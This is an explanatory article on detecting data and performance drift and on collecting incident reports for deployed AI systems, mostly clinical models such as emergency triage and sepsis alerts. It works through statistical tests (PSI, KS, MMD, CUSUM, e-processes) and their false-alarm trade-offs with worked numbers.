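# Drift Detection and Incident Reporting for Monitoring AI Risk Across Populations

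## What drift, incidents and population-level risk are

An AI system that did well in testing can get worse once people use it, and it can do harm that is too thinly spread for any one user to notice. Drift detection compares a system's recent inputs, accuracy or behaviour with those of an earlier period and looks for statistical change. Incident reporting collects accounts of harm, and often of near misses, from the people who saw them. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have long learned from incident reports. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that AI still lacks the institutions to collect such reports consistently and the methods to interpret them.

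Suppose 200 hospitals use the same triage model, software that reads what a nurse records about each arriving emergency patient and ranks how urgently that patient needs a doctor. Each hospital sees 1,000 emergency patients a month. The model misses 20 of them, meaning it ranks them as able to wait when they need urgent care. Then the company that supplies the hospitals' record software replaces the free-text box for the patient's complaint with a list of codes. The model loses some detail it relied on, and the number of missed patients rises from 20 per thousand to 22.

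At one hospital, that means two more missed patients a month. Chance alone typically moves the monthly count by four or five, so a hospital would record 22 or more missed patients in about one month in three even if nothing had changed. Across all 200 hospitals, the monthly total rises from 4,000 to 4,400, while chance typically moves it by only about 60. Over a year, 4,800 more patients wait who should not have. To have an 80% chance of catching the rise with a 5% false alarm rate (how often a monitor signals a change when none has occurred), an analyst needs data on roughly 80,000 patients before the change and 80,000 after it. The whole group sees 80,000 patients in twelve days, whereas one hospital would take almost seven years.

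*Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) tested a triage tool built on a large language model on about 10,000 past emergency cases, then replaced the text of each patient's complaint with a code from a standard list designed for primary care. The share of patients whom the tool ranked as less urgent than the hospital had rose from 13.1% to 27.6%. Exact accuracy still improved, from 57.5% to 60.1%, because the tool also overrated fewer patients. A hospital that tracked only exact matches would have seen the improvement and missed the rise in underrated patients. The results of another tool, which used a more rigid statistical model, barely changed under the same recoding, perhaps because it relied less on the wording of the complaint.

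### Harm rate and exposure

Population-level risk is the harm to expect across everyone a system touches. Exposure is the amount of use in which a given harm could occur: miles driven, conversations held or, here, patients triaged. The harm rate is harm divided by exposure. So:

population-level risk = harm rate × exposure

In the triage case, 22 per thousand × 200,000 patients gives 4,400 missed patients a month. Some of them will come to no harm from an hour's wait, but counting each as a harm keeps the arithmetic simple.

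Total harm can rise while each use becomes safer. Suppose the model's maker retrains it and lowers the rate of missed patients to 15 per thousand, and another 200 hospitals buy it because of the improvement. Exposure doubles to 400,000 patients a month, and the model misses 6,000 of them. Compared with the original model, the risk to each patient has fallen by a quarter, but the total has grown by half (2 × 0.75 = 1.5). Total harm grows whenever exposure rises by a larger factor than the harm rate falls.

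Mengesha and colleagues estimated this pattern for chatbots in the United States. In their estimates, conversations in which users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Those in which the chatbot encouraged such thoughts, or failed to discourage them, rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The harm rate fell from 60% to 33%, but the number of harmful conversations rose by two-thirds. These figures are rough because they extrapolate from OpenAI's published statistics to every chatbot on the market. After accounting for that uncertainty, the team gave only 59% weight to the conclusion that use was growing and the harm rate falling.

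Whether a higher total is bad depends on what would have happened without the model, because nurses working without one miss patients too. If the 200 new hospitals were missing 25 per thousand before they bought the software, they now miss 2,000 fewer patients a month because of it.

A population-wide rate also hides who is harmed. If patients over 80 made up 5% of arrivals and all of the extra missed patients, a rise of two per thousand overall would be a rise of 40 per thousand among them. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) warn in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that averages can mask this kind of decline in performance. Even before the recoding in Heerschap and colleagues' experiment, the language-model tool underrated 26.3% of patients with acute neurological complaints, twice the share it underrated overall.

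### Who knows what, and what counts as an incident

The company that built the triage model is its provider, the organisation that develops an AI system or places it on the market. Each hospital is a deployer, an organisation that uses the system in its own work. In the invented case, the provider receives the inputs from all 200 sites but not the patients' outcomes. Each hospital knows its own patients' outcomes but nothing about the other 199 sites.

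The label is the patient's true outcome, which an analyst compares with the model's output. Labels often arrive late, and some never arrive because a patient sent home may fall ill somewhere else. They can also be open to dispute. Heerschap and colleagues observe that a patient with stroke-like symptoms can belong near the front of the queue even if tests later rule out a stroke, so the final diagnosis alone doesn't show whether the ranking was right.

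An incident is an event in which an AI system contributed to harm. For example, the model ranks a woman with a bleed in the brain as able to wait, and she loses her speech in the waiting room. If a nurse overrules the ranking in time, the event is a near miss, which could have caused harm but did not. Databases and laws define incidents differently, and some leave out near misses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) also lists as unsolved how to count harm that one model spreads over many people or many deployments. The switch to codes, for example, could be counted as one incident, as 200, or as 4,800 a year.

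### Three kinds of drift in the data

Drift is a change after deployment in a model's inputs, in the relation between inputs and outcomes, or in the model's own behaviour. The model's behaviour can change suddenly if the provider installs a new version. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) gives the standard definitions for changes in the data. Here X stands for what the model reads about a patient, Y for the outcome and P for how often something occurs.

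- Covariate shift: the inputs change while the relation between input and outcome stays the same. P(X) moves and P(Y given X) does not. A retirement village opens near the hospital and more arrivals are elderly, but an 80-year-old with chest pain is as likely to need urgent care as before.
- Label shift: the frequency of the outcomes changes while the inputs typical of each outcome stay the same. P(Y) moves and P(X given Y) does not. A hard flu season brings in more urgent cases, and they look like the urgent cases of earlier years.
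- Concept drift: the relation between input and outcome changes, so the same input now calls for a different answer. P(Y given X) moves. After the switch to codes, "abdominal pain" also covers patients whose pain a nurse would once have described as sudden and tearing, so the same entry stands for a sicker group.

Real changes usually combine more than one kind of drift. The new codes also alter how often each complaint appears in the records, so the hospitals get concept drift and a change in inputs together. This makes the drift easier to detect, because a monitor can detect a change in inputs without waiting for labels. Pure concept drift leaves the inputs unchanged, so monitoring them would not reveal it.

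AI tools are becoming a source of such changes. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), researchers inserted AI-written chart summaries into patient records and had a language model write up the hospital stay. Its write-ups were less accurate than when the inserted text was copied human notes of the same length, by almost half a point on a five-point scale when the most text was inserted. Rewording the human notes with AI made no difference, which suggests that the content of the AI summaries caused the drop, not their style.

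### What each method can and cannot see

| Event at the hospitals | Drift monitor | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint codes replace free text; two more missed patients per thousand | Change in inputs shows quickly; the missed patients show only in pooled labels | A few more reports, lost among the usual number |
| More elderly patients arrive; the model ranks them as well as anyone else | Alarm without added danger to each patient | Nothing to report |
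| The model has underrated heart attacks in women since its first day | No alarm | Visible if staff recognise the pattern and report it |
| One patient dies after a freak output | Lost in the average | A detailed account |
| The number of hospitals doubles | No alarm if the new sites resemble the old | Twice the reports, with no count of patients to set against them |

The alarm over elderly patients comes from treating change as harm. Dolin and colleagues propose separate statistical tests for whether the data have changed and whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance fixed in advance. Testing performance normally requires labels, which is why many monitors in practice track only the inputs, and harm has to be inferred.

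The monitor's failure to raise an alarm about heart attacks in women is harder to fix. A monitor compares the present with a baseline, so it detects no change if the fault was already there during the baseline period. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) documented a fault of this type at the University of Michigan's hospital, in a model that predicted which inpatients would catch a gut infection. The model's Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome, worsened from 0.163 on the previous year's stored records to 0.189 in live use. Most of the loss in performance arose because the live system extracted and processed data differently from the research database. Patients and care had changed less than one might expect, even in a pandemic year. If a monitor had used the first live month as its baseline, that baseline would have included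 the extraction problem.

Incident reports need no baseline, and they can describe a fault that nobody had thought to measure, along with the patient, the output and the circumstances. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

Incident reports are incomplete. In the surveys pooled by *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey*, about 45% of health professionals had encountered harm or malfunction involving a medical device, but about 17% had ever reported any. Some reports also come late. US manufacturers have 30 days to report such events to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Of 4.4 million reports from 2019 to 2022, 71% met the deadline and 9% took more than 180 days, according to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may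 prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*.

Suppose triage staff report one in 20 missed patients. The 200 hospitals then file 200 reports a month before the switch to codes and 220 after it, or about one per hospital, and the monthly total typically varies by 14 by chance. A reporting drive at a handful of sites would add more reports than the switch did. The reports also don't include the number of patients triaged, so calculating a harm rate requires getting that number elsewhere.

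Some faults exist only across a group of cases. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, imagine a device that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease that only 30 of them have. No individual prediction is wrong, since a patient with an 80% chance of disease may be healthy, so no individual report can show the fault. In their triage example, doctors ignore a tool they find useless, and no one files a report.

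### Why testing before release does not replace them

Even a large test of the triage model could not have included a code list that the hospitals had not yet adopted. Tests also tend to be small and selective. Device trials enrol relatively few, carefully chosen patients, as *National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel, 2013–2024* notes, and some dangers appear only in wider use. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, a 2026 review, found external or multi-site validation in only 5.5% of the records it charted.

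*Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (Mansuri, Chavoshi and colleagues, 2026) compares how software that flags blood clots in the lungs performed in testing and in use. In the 499-case test behind its US clearance, the software flagged 94.9% of the scans that showed a clot. In use at 17 facilities, 3,279 of 30,678 scans showed a clot, and the software flagged 86.8% of them, about 265 fewer than it would have at the clearance test's rate. The researchers call the comparison illustrative, and the software version and the mix of patients may have differed. The mix of cases could affect the comparison a great deal, because the software found 99.3% of the clots that straddle the main artery but only 72.9% of those in its smallest branches, and the public summary of the clearance test does not report how many of each it contained.

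The labels in that study came from radiologists' reports, so a radiologist had reported every clot that the software missed. A hospital would be very unlikely to file an incident report on any of them. A drift monitor might not have raised an alert either, if the software had performed this way since installation. The gap was found because someone collected labels on a large scale and compared them with an outside figure. This is one form of post-market monitoring, the planned collection and analysis of data on a product after its release. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for such monitoring.

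### The order of the work

In the triage case, analysts first choose a baseline, the period or dataset with which they compare current data. It might be the twelve months before the hospitals adopted the codes. To detect drift, they monitor the inputs, accuracy as labels arrive, and the model's own behaviour. Meanwhile, staff report what they see. Analysts combine these reports with a count of patients triaged to estimate the rate of harm and the total. The response could be to restore the free-text box, switch the model off or ask the provider to retrain it. If the harm is severe enough, the law may require the provider or the hospital to notify an authority. To decide whether to act at all 200 sites, the authority needs to know which version of the model each site runs, when the site adopted the codes, and how many patients it has triaged since.

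## Detecting changes in the data a model receives

To detect a change in inputs, an analyst chooses a baseline, decides what to compare, calculates how far the current data differ from the baseline, and raises an alarm if the difference passes a threshold. Guan and colleagues write this as

δ(P_ref, P_cur) > ε

where P_ref is the distribution of the data in the baseline, P_cur the distribution in a recent window such as the last month, δ a measure of the difference and ε the threshold. None of this needs labels, so the hospitals in the triage example could start checking within days of the switch from free text to codes.

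### Choosing the baseline

A fixed baseline stays the same for as long as the model is in use, so small changes add up against it and slow drift eventually shows. But after a few years, almost everything looks different from the baseline. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* compared emergency visits from 2018 to 2023 with those of 2016 and 2017, for a model that predicts at triage who will need admission. The presenting complaint passed the usual cut-off for a large change in all but one quarter, so an alarm set at that cut-off would have sounded for most of the six years and been little help to staff in spotting a recent change.

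A rolling baseline moves forward with the data, so a monitor might compare each month with the month before. This adapts to lasting, harmless changes and works well for detecting abrupt ones, but it can miss slow drift completely. Suppose the hospitals' patients fall into three age bands: 50% are under 40, 30% are 40 to 64 and 20% are 65 or older. Over ten months, the shares move in equal steps to 35%, 35% and 30%. The whole change scores about 0.10 on the population stability index (PSI), a common measure of change whose formula is given below. Many analysts start to pay attention at about that level. Each monthly step scores only about 0.001, because the PSI grows roughly with the square of the change. A monitor that only compares neighbouring months would therefore never come close to raising an alarm.

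A rolling baseline also comes to include sudden faults. One month after the switch to codes, the baseline contains only coded data, so the alarm stops even though the model still misses the extra patients.

Fixed and rolling baselines fail in opposite ways and take little effort to run side by side, so there is rarely a good reason to use only one. CUSUM charts can also catch slow drift by adding up small deviations until the total is large enough to trigger an alert. Seasonal changes require comparing the same period across years, such as this January with last January, because winter patients differ from the yearly average even when nothing is wrong. Someone should check the model's accuracy on any baseline data before using it for comparison.

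### Choosing what to compare

The simplest method is to compare features one at a time, such as age, heart rate or complaint code, so that an alarm shows which feature changed. But the relationship between features can change while each one looks stable on its own. For example, the correlation between age and obesity can shift as lifestyles change, according to *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026), a review by an expert group that the UK's medicines regulator convened.

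Images and free text have no ready-made columns to compare. Analysts usually use a neural network to turn each image or text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar inputs, and then compare the embeddings.

A third option is to monitor the model's own outputs, which has the advantage of detecting only changes that the model reacts to. Rotalinti and colleagues describe an AI system for breast screening that began recalling three times as many women after a software update to the mammography equipment. The model and the women being screened were the same, but the update had altered the brightness of the pixels. Counting recalls would have revealed the problem, while monitoring patients' ages and histories would have missed it.

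A model's average output can hide changes in its inputs, though. In credit scoring, one characteristic of the applicants may shift towards lower risk while another shifts towards higher risk. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) warn in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* that an analyst who looks only at the average predicted risk would then wrongly conclude that nothing had changed.

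### Measuring the difference

For a single numerical feature, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test is a good default. Let F(x) be the share of patients whose value is x or lower. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

D = max over x of |F_ref(x) − F_cur(x)|

In the age example, the share of patients under 40 fell from 50% to 35%, a gap of 0.15, and the share under 65 fell from 80% to 70%, a gap of 0.10. D is therefore at least 0.15. With n baseline records and m current ones, a gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 1.36 × √((n + m)/(nm)). Chance alone would produce a gap that large in about 5% of comparisons. The threshold is 0.061 for 1,000 patients on each side and 0.19 for 100, so a single hospital would catch this change with a month of patients but could easily miss it with three days' worth. The KS test is less sensitive at the extremes of a distribution,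 and Dolin and colleagues suggest the related Anderson-Darling test where rare values matter. The KS test also needs values with a natural order, which complaint codes lack.

The PSI handles categories as well as numbers sorted into groups. It is standard in banking, where lenders wait a year or so to learn which borrowers default and want an earlier sign that their applicants have changed. If q is a group's share in the baseline and p its share now, then

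PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p/q)

with the sum running over all groups. For the three age bands:

| Age band | Baseline (q) | Now (p) | p − q | ln(p/q) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 0.50 | 0.35 | −0.15 | −0.357 | 0.0535 |
| 40 to 64 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.154 | 0.0077 |
| 65 or older | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.0405 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | | | 0.1017 |

The result depends on how the analyst draws the groups. If a group is empty in one of the two periods, the logarithm is infinite, and software typically substitutes a small number for the zero. The switch from free text to codes would create such empty groups, because every code is a new category.

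Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares many features at once, which makes it a natural choice for embeddings. It relies on a kernel k, a function that scores how similar two records are, usually from near 0 for very different records to 1 for identical ones. With x and x′ standing for baseline records and y and y′ for current ones,

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

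If pairs within the baseline have an average similarity of 0.60, pairs within the current data 0.62, and mixed pairs 0.55, then MMD² is 0.60 + 0.62 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.12. If the old and new records came from the same distribution, mixed pairs would be about as similar as the others and MMD² would be close to zero. To see how large a value could arise by chance, the analyst shuffles the old and new records together many times and recalculates MMD² each time. The result depends heavily on the kernel, especially on how quickly similarity falls with distance.

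The last method is to train a classifier to tell old records from new ones. The analyst labels baseline records 0 and current records 1, trains on part of the data and tests on the rest. The usual score is the AUROC, which here is the chance that the classifier rates a randomly chosen new record as more likely to be new than a randomly chosen old one. A score of 0.5 means it cannot tell them apart, and 1 means it always can. In the emergency-admission simulation, such a classifier reached 0.701. This method suits mixed data with many columns, and the features the classifier relies on point to what has changed. It needs enough records to train on, and the analyst has to remove anything that gives away the date, such as a visit number, or the classifier will score close to 1 even if nothing else has changed.

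Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, compared these methods on a public dataset of census records with 14 features, and created drift by adding up to 20 years to people's ages. The KS test signalled on up to 90% of the days with drift, the classifier on up to 46%, and MMD with default settings on almost none. The design favoured KS, since only one feature changed and MMD measures drift across all 14 together. The result is still a reason not to rely on the software's default kernel for MMD.

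### Setting the threshold

In the most common convention, a PSI below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 means moderate change, and above 0.25 means large change. Some sources, including *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, use 0.2 instead of 0.25 as the upper threshold. Du Pisanie and colleagues note that such rules of thumb are hard to justify statistically.

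The cut-offs do not account for sample size. Even when nothing has changed, a PSI with k groups averages roughly (k − 1) × (1/n + 1/m), where n and m are the sizes of the two samples. One of the triage hospitals sees about 33 emergency patients a day. If it sorted them into ten groups each day and compared them with a large baseline, the PSI would average about 9/33, or 0.27, without any change in the patients, and 0.27 already counts as a large change. Singh found that, with no drift, the PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days when each day had 50 records, on 12 days when it had 150, and on fewer than two when it had 200. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe an alternative, which is to draw many random samples of the same size as the current one from the baseline distribution, calculate the PSI of each, and set the threshold at the value that only 5% of them exceed.

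Testing many features creates false alarms too. If analysts test 50 stable, independent features, each at the 5% level, the chance of no false alarms is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so the chance of at least one is about 92%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which lowers the level for each test to 0.1% and the chance of any false alarm to just under 5%. It also makes each test less sensitive. With 1,000 patients on each side, the gap that the KS test needs to raise an alarm rises from 6.1 percentage points to 8.7.

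A milder correction, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false alarms among the features it flags. Each feature's p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if nothing had changed. The analyst ranks the 50 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank i at which the p-value is no more than 0.05 × i/50, and flags every feature up to that rank. This makes more sense than Bonferroni when several features are likely to move together and checking a false alarm takes someone only an hour.

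Neither correction accounts for repeating the tests over time. If each monthly round has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 46%. Dolin and colleagues recommend procedures that control false alarms across a continuing stream of tests. Singh attributes a large drop in false alarms to the Bonferroni correction, but the paper's tables show identical counts with and without it, so the experiment does not support that claim.

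*AEGIS*, a proposed system for governing medical AI after release, applies a KS test with a Bonferroni correction to each feature and uses the share of features that changed as its drift score. Minor drift starts at 30% and major drift above 90%. It set these limits from how much the score varied during an early stable period, which is sounder than borrowing a cut-off from banking. But a simple share treats all features as equally important. If the complaint were the only one of 50 triage features to change, the score would be only 2% and would not trigger an alarm, however much the model depended on the complaint.

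Very large samples cause the opposite problem, because tests then flag changes too small to matter. Suppose the share of patients aged 65 or older rises from 20.0% to 20.5% from one month to the next. One hospital with 1,000 patients in each month could not tell this from chance. Pooled across 200 hospitals, with 200,000 patients in each month, chance would produce such a difference less than once in 10,000 comparisons, so any test would flag it. The change is real but almost certainly trivial, with a PSI of about 0.0002. For this reason, du Pisanie and colleagues propose measuring effect size instead of relying on the p-value. An analyst can require both a significant result and a minimum size of change, fixed in advance.

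### When changed inputs matter

The size of a change in the data is a poor guide to its harm. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* notes that a large covariate shift can be benign or harmful, depending on where it falls relative to the model's decision boundary, where the model's output switches from one answer to another. Many more patients with obvious heart attacks would change the triage model's inputs a lot but cause few extra errors, because the model ranks such patients correctly. A smaller rise in patients with vague symptoms could cause many errors. In *How data drift impacts the safety and interpretability of machine learning models*, adding just 5% more noise to glucose readings made a model overpredict dangerously low blood sugar, because it treated the noise as sudden drops.

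Concept drift can do harm even when the inputs don't change. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) built a simulation from a survey of mental health among technology workers. Their model predicted who had sought treatment, mainly from whether a person's condition interfered with work. They then weakened that link in steps to half its original strength, as if people had begun to treat themselves. The model's precision, the share of people it flagged who had in fact sought treatment, fell from 0.78 to 0.69. By design, the KS test on the key input never came near an alarm, and its p-value stayed above 0.24. Another measure, applied to all 22 inputs, was a bigger problem for monitoring because it raised sporadic alerts unrelated to the size of the drift. A team that investigated them would have found nothing while the drift continued to grow.

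### Input monitoring and accuracy monitoring on clinical data

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) compared performance monitoring with data drift detection on 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Ontario, taken before and after Covid-19 arrived. The model looked for 14 conditions. Its average AUROC, the chance that it scores an image with a condition above one without, barely changed during the first wave, but an MMD test on the images and the model's outputs detected a change after some delay.

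The researchers conclude that accuracy is a poor proxy for drift. The same result also shows that drift is weak evidence of lost accuracy, since the test raised an alarm over a model that was performing as well as before on average. When the researchers artificially raised the share of patients from one hospital site, the overall scores changed by less than 3%, which hid larger changes in the scores for individual conditions.

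Sample size strongly affected detection in these experiments. The test detected a 40% increase in the proportion of men with 4,000 images on each side, but never with 500. A small hospital might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays. Sensitivity also varied for reasons the team could not explain. A 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger an alarm, while patients over 65 had to increase by 30%.

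Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, studied a model that predicted death in hospital within two weeks, using data from 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. They applied MMD to the model's outputs, which had worked best on artificial shifts. The monitor detected no shift when two hospitals upgraded their troponin test, which detects damage to the heart. It did detect a shift when another hospital changed how often it ordered two other blood tests, and the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. Someone reading the hospitals' change logs might well have expected the new troponin test to matter more. The team detected no shift from the pandemic when they compared the whole period with earlier years, but they detected one in April 2020 when they looked at 14 days at a time.

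*Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2025) also provides evidence that input changes can predict lost accuracy. The study grouped the years 2008 to 2019 at a Boston hospital by how similar the patient data were, and separately by how well mortality models trained in one year worked in another. The groupings matched, and both split around the hospital's move from the ninth to the tenth edition of the international disease codes. This is encouraging for cases like the triage model's switch to codes, but the match is based on twelve yearly batches and essentially one large event.

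None of these clinical studies reports how often an input alarm coincided with real harm, but an experiment outside medicine does. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) set several monitors to the same 5% false alarm rate and tested them on a model for wireless networks. The input monitor raised an alarm in 38% of harmful periods, when the model's error had grown by at least half, and in 31% of harmless periods, when it had hardly grown. A monitor that estimated the error itself raised an alarm in 82% of harmful periods and 9% of harmless ones. If the two kinds of period were equally common, 55% of the input alarms would be right, against 90% of the error alarms. Averaging over five periods improved the error monitor but made the input monitor worse, raising its alarm rate in harmless periods to 53%. This makes sense because the inputs had changed in those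 periods too, and more data made the change clearer. Hospitals may differ, but the result supports treating an input alarm as a reason to check accuracy.

### The sepsis alert that a hospital switched off

In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first Covid-19 patient arrived, the University of Michigan's hospital turned off a widely used model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model, from the records company Epic, gave each patient a score from 0 to 100, and the hospital sent staff an alert at a score of 6. According to Piatek, in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, nurses had raised the problem, reporting more alerts than they could cope with. The hospital's clinical AI governing committee decided to turn the model off.

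In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), one of whom chaired that committee, attribute the spurious alerts to a changed relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Fever in a hospital patient had been a useful sign of bacterial infection before the pandemic, but now it often meant Covid-19. In the terms used here, this is concept drift, and it occurred alongside a large change in who was in hospital.

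*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts in the third week before each health system's first Covid-19 case with those in the third week after it. The number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, as hospitals cancelled planned surgery. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, and the share of patients who triggered one rose from 9% to 21%. The change in patients may by itself explain much of the rise. Those who remained were sicker, so some of the extra alerts were probably correct. The study did not measure the model's accuracy, so these figures don't show how much of the increase was error.

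Monitoring the model's outputs would have picked up the rise, though perhaps not with the usual cut-offs. If an analyst had grouped patients at the 24 hospitals by whether they had an alert, the PSI between the two weeks would have been about 0.10. That barely counts as a moderate change, although the nurses at Michigan had found the increase untenable.

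## Detecting a fall in accuracy when outcomes arrive late or never

The hospital in Michigan could not tell from the number of alerts how many were wrong. Finding that out requires labels, but these often arrive late or never, and the model can change them. The methods are easiest to follow in a case without these problems, where an analyst learns the true outcomes of 100 triage patients every week.

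### Adding up small excesses

Suppose the triage model ranked 10 of every 100 patients wrongly during the baseline period, counting errors in both directions. Chance typically moves the weekly count by about three. A simple rule is to investigate any week with more than 19 errors, three standard deviations above the expected 10. But this rule is applied to each week separately, so a run of mildly bad weeks never triggers an investigation.

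A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, does the adding up. Each week the analyst takes the running total, adds the new errors, subtracts a fixed allowance, and resets the total to zero if it has gone negative:

S = max(0, previous S + errors − 12.5)

The allowance of 12.5 is halfway between the 10 errors expected and the 15 the analyst most wants to detect. The alarm sounds when S exceeds 10.

| Week | Errors | Errors − 12.5 | S |
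|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | −3.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 14 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 15 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 17 | 4.5 | 12.0 (alarm) |

The worst week had 17 errors, so the single-week limit of 19 never triggered. If the error rate stays at 10%, each rule gives roughly one false alarm a decade. If the rate rises to 15%, CUSUM takes about five weeks on average to detect the change, and the single-week limit takes more than nine. For a rise to 13%, CUSUM takes about 12 weeks and the single-week limit about 31.

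The chart depends heavily on the expected number of errors. If the model's true error rate had always been 12%, but the analyst estimated it at 10% because the baseline happened to contain few errors, the chart would raise a false alarm within about seven months on average.

The analyst also has to choose how to count errors. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 arrivals need urgent care and the model misses a fifth of them, which is 20 patients. In a bad flu season, 120 of every 1,000 need urgent care, and the same model misses 24. This change is called label shift, and it would eventually cause a false alarm on a chart of misses per thousand arrivals, but not on a chart of misses per urgent patient. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) makes a similar correction for models that predict loan defaults. It takes each month's total number of defaults as given, so a general rise in defaults doesn't set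 off the monitor.

### False alarms and detection delay

Any such chart has a mean time between false alarms and an average delay in detecting a real problem, and improving one generally worsens the other. If the analyst lowers the alarm threshold in the example from 10 to 5, the chart detects a rise to 15% in under three weeks but gives a false alarm about once a year. With a threshold of 15, false alarms are more than a century apart, but the delay grows to almost seven weeks. Collecting more labels each week is the main way to improve both. Prathapan, a researcher at the FDA, has presented a tool that calculates the chart's settings and expected delay from the false alarm rate a hospital will accept.

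*Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2026) tested CUSUM on software that looks for breast cancer in mammograms, using the share of negative results to detect abrupt drift. When the drift was 1.5 times the metric's standard deviation, the chart caught it in five days on average, with 293 days between false alarms. That is fast, but the drift was large. At a clinic that screens 40 women a day with software that clears 85% of them, it would be a change of more than eight percentage points. The share of negatives can be tracked without labels, but it can also rise because the women screened are healthier.

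An earlier paper by much the same team, *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models*, shows how long smaller drifts can take to detect. In its simulations, a performance score fell from 0.86 to 0.83 and varied by 0.05 from day to day. With the most sensitive setting, detection took 26 days and false alarms came about every 404 days. When the team raised the allowance above the size of the drift, the delay grew to 184 days. In the paper's test on mammograms, the drift the chart detected was an improvement, caused by a noise filter that made the software better at clearing healthy women.

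Both papers rely on drift that began on a known day, as does much of the field's evidence. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) found 39 sources that described monitoring methods in enough detail to review. A third were simulation studies, and only nine reported that anyone had tested or used the method in a clinic.

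False alarms also add up across sites. If each of the 200 triage hospitals ran a chart that averaged 293 days between false alarms, together they would have about 250 false alarms a year.

How long a hospital can wait for outcomes depends on how fast a model's accuracy falls. Young and Steele studied this decline in 2022 with 1.83 million discharge records from Maryland hospitals, dated 2016 to 2018. According to Guan and colleagues' summary, the study tracked the AUROC, accuracy, precision and recall of four models over two and a half years. The models predicted death in hospital at the time of emergency admission. They stayed useful for more than a year and declined gradually. Ten-fold cross-validation, which trains a model on nine-tenths of the records and tests it on the rest, did not predict well how long they would last. This is unsurprising, because the training and test records come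 from the same period.

At that pace, a five-week delay does little damage. But the data come from one state, stop before the pandemic and have an unusually good label, since a hospital always knows whether a patient died there. They show a slow decline in accuracy and offer little guidance on a sudden change such as the triage hospitals' switch to codes.

### Looking at the data again and again

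Many teams run an ordinary significance test every day or week instead of using a chart, and investigate when the p-value drops below 0.05. That threshold gives a 5% chance of a false alarm only if the team tests once, at a sample size fixed in advance. Each further test adds to that chance, as with the monthly tests on inputs. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 19% after ten evenly spaced tests on a growing sample and about 32% after 50, and it approaches 100% if the testing never stops.

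*Who Drifted* (2026) measured how often repeated testing raises false alarms, using data from evaluations of language models. A rolling-window test, repeated at every observation, raised a false alarm in 75% of the drift-free runs on one dataset and 67% on another. A test designed for repeated checks raised one in 3%. The rolling-window test also appeared to detect real drift quickly, partly because it had already raised an alarm before the drift began in 16 of 60 runs on the first dataset.

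Tests that stay valid at every look work like a bet. A gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the claim that the error rate is still 10%. Each error multiplies the stake by 1.5, which is 15% divided by 10%. Each correct ranking multiplies it by 0.944, which is 85% divided by 90%. If the error rate really is 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 0.944 = 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most one in 20. The analyst can therefore check the stake after each patient and stop at any time. Statisticians call the stake an e-process.

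Over the six weeks in the table above, the stake ends each week at 0.53, 0.11, 0.24, 1.3, 4.4 and 38. It passes 20 in week six, the same week as the CUSUM alarm.

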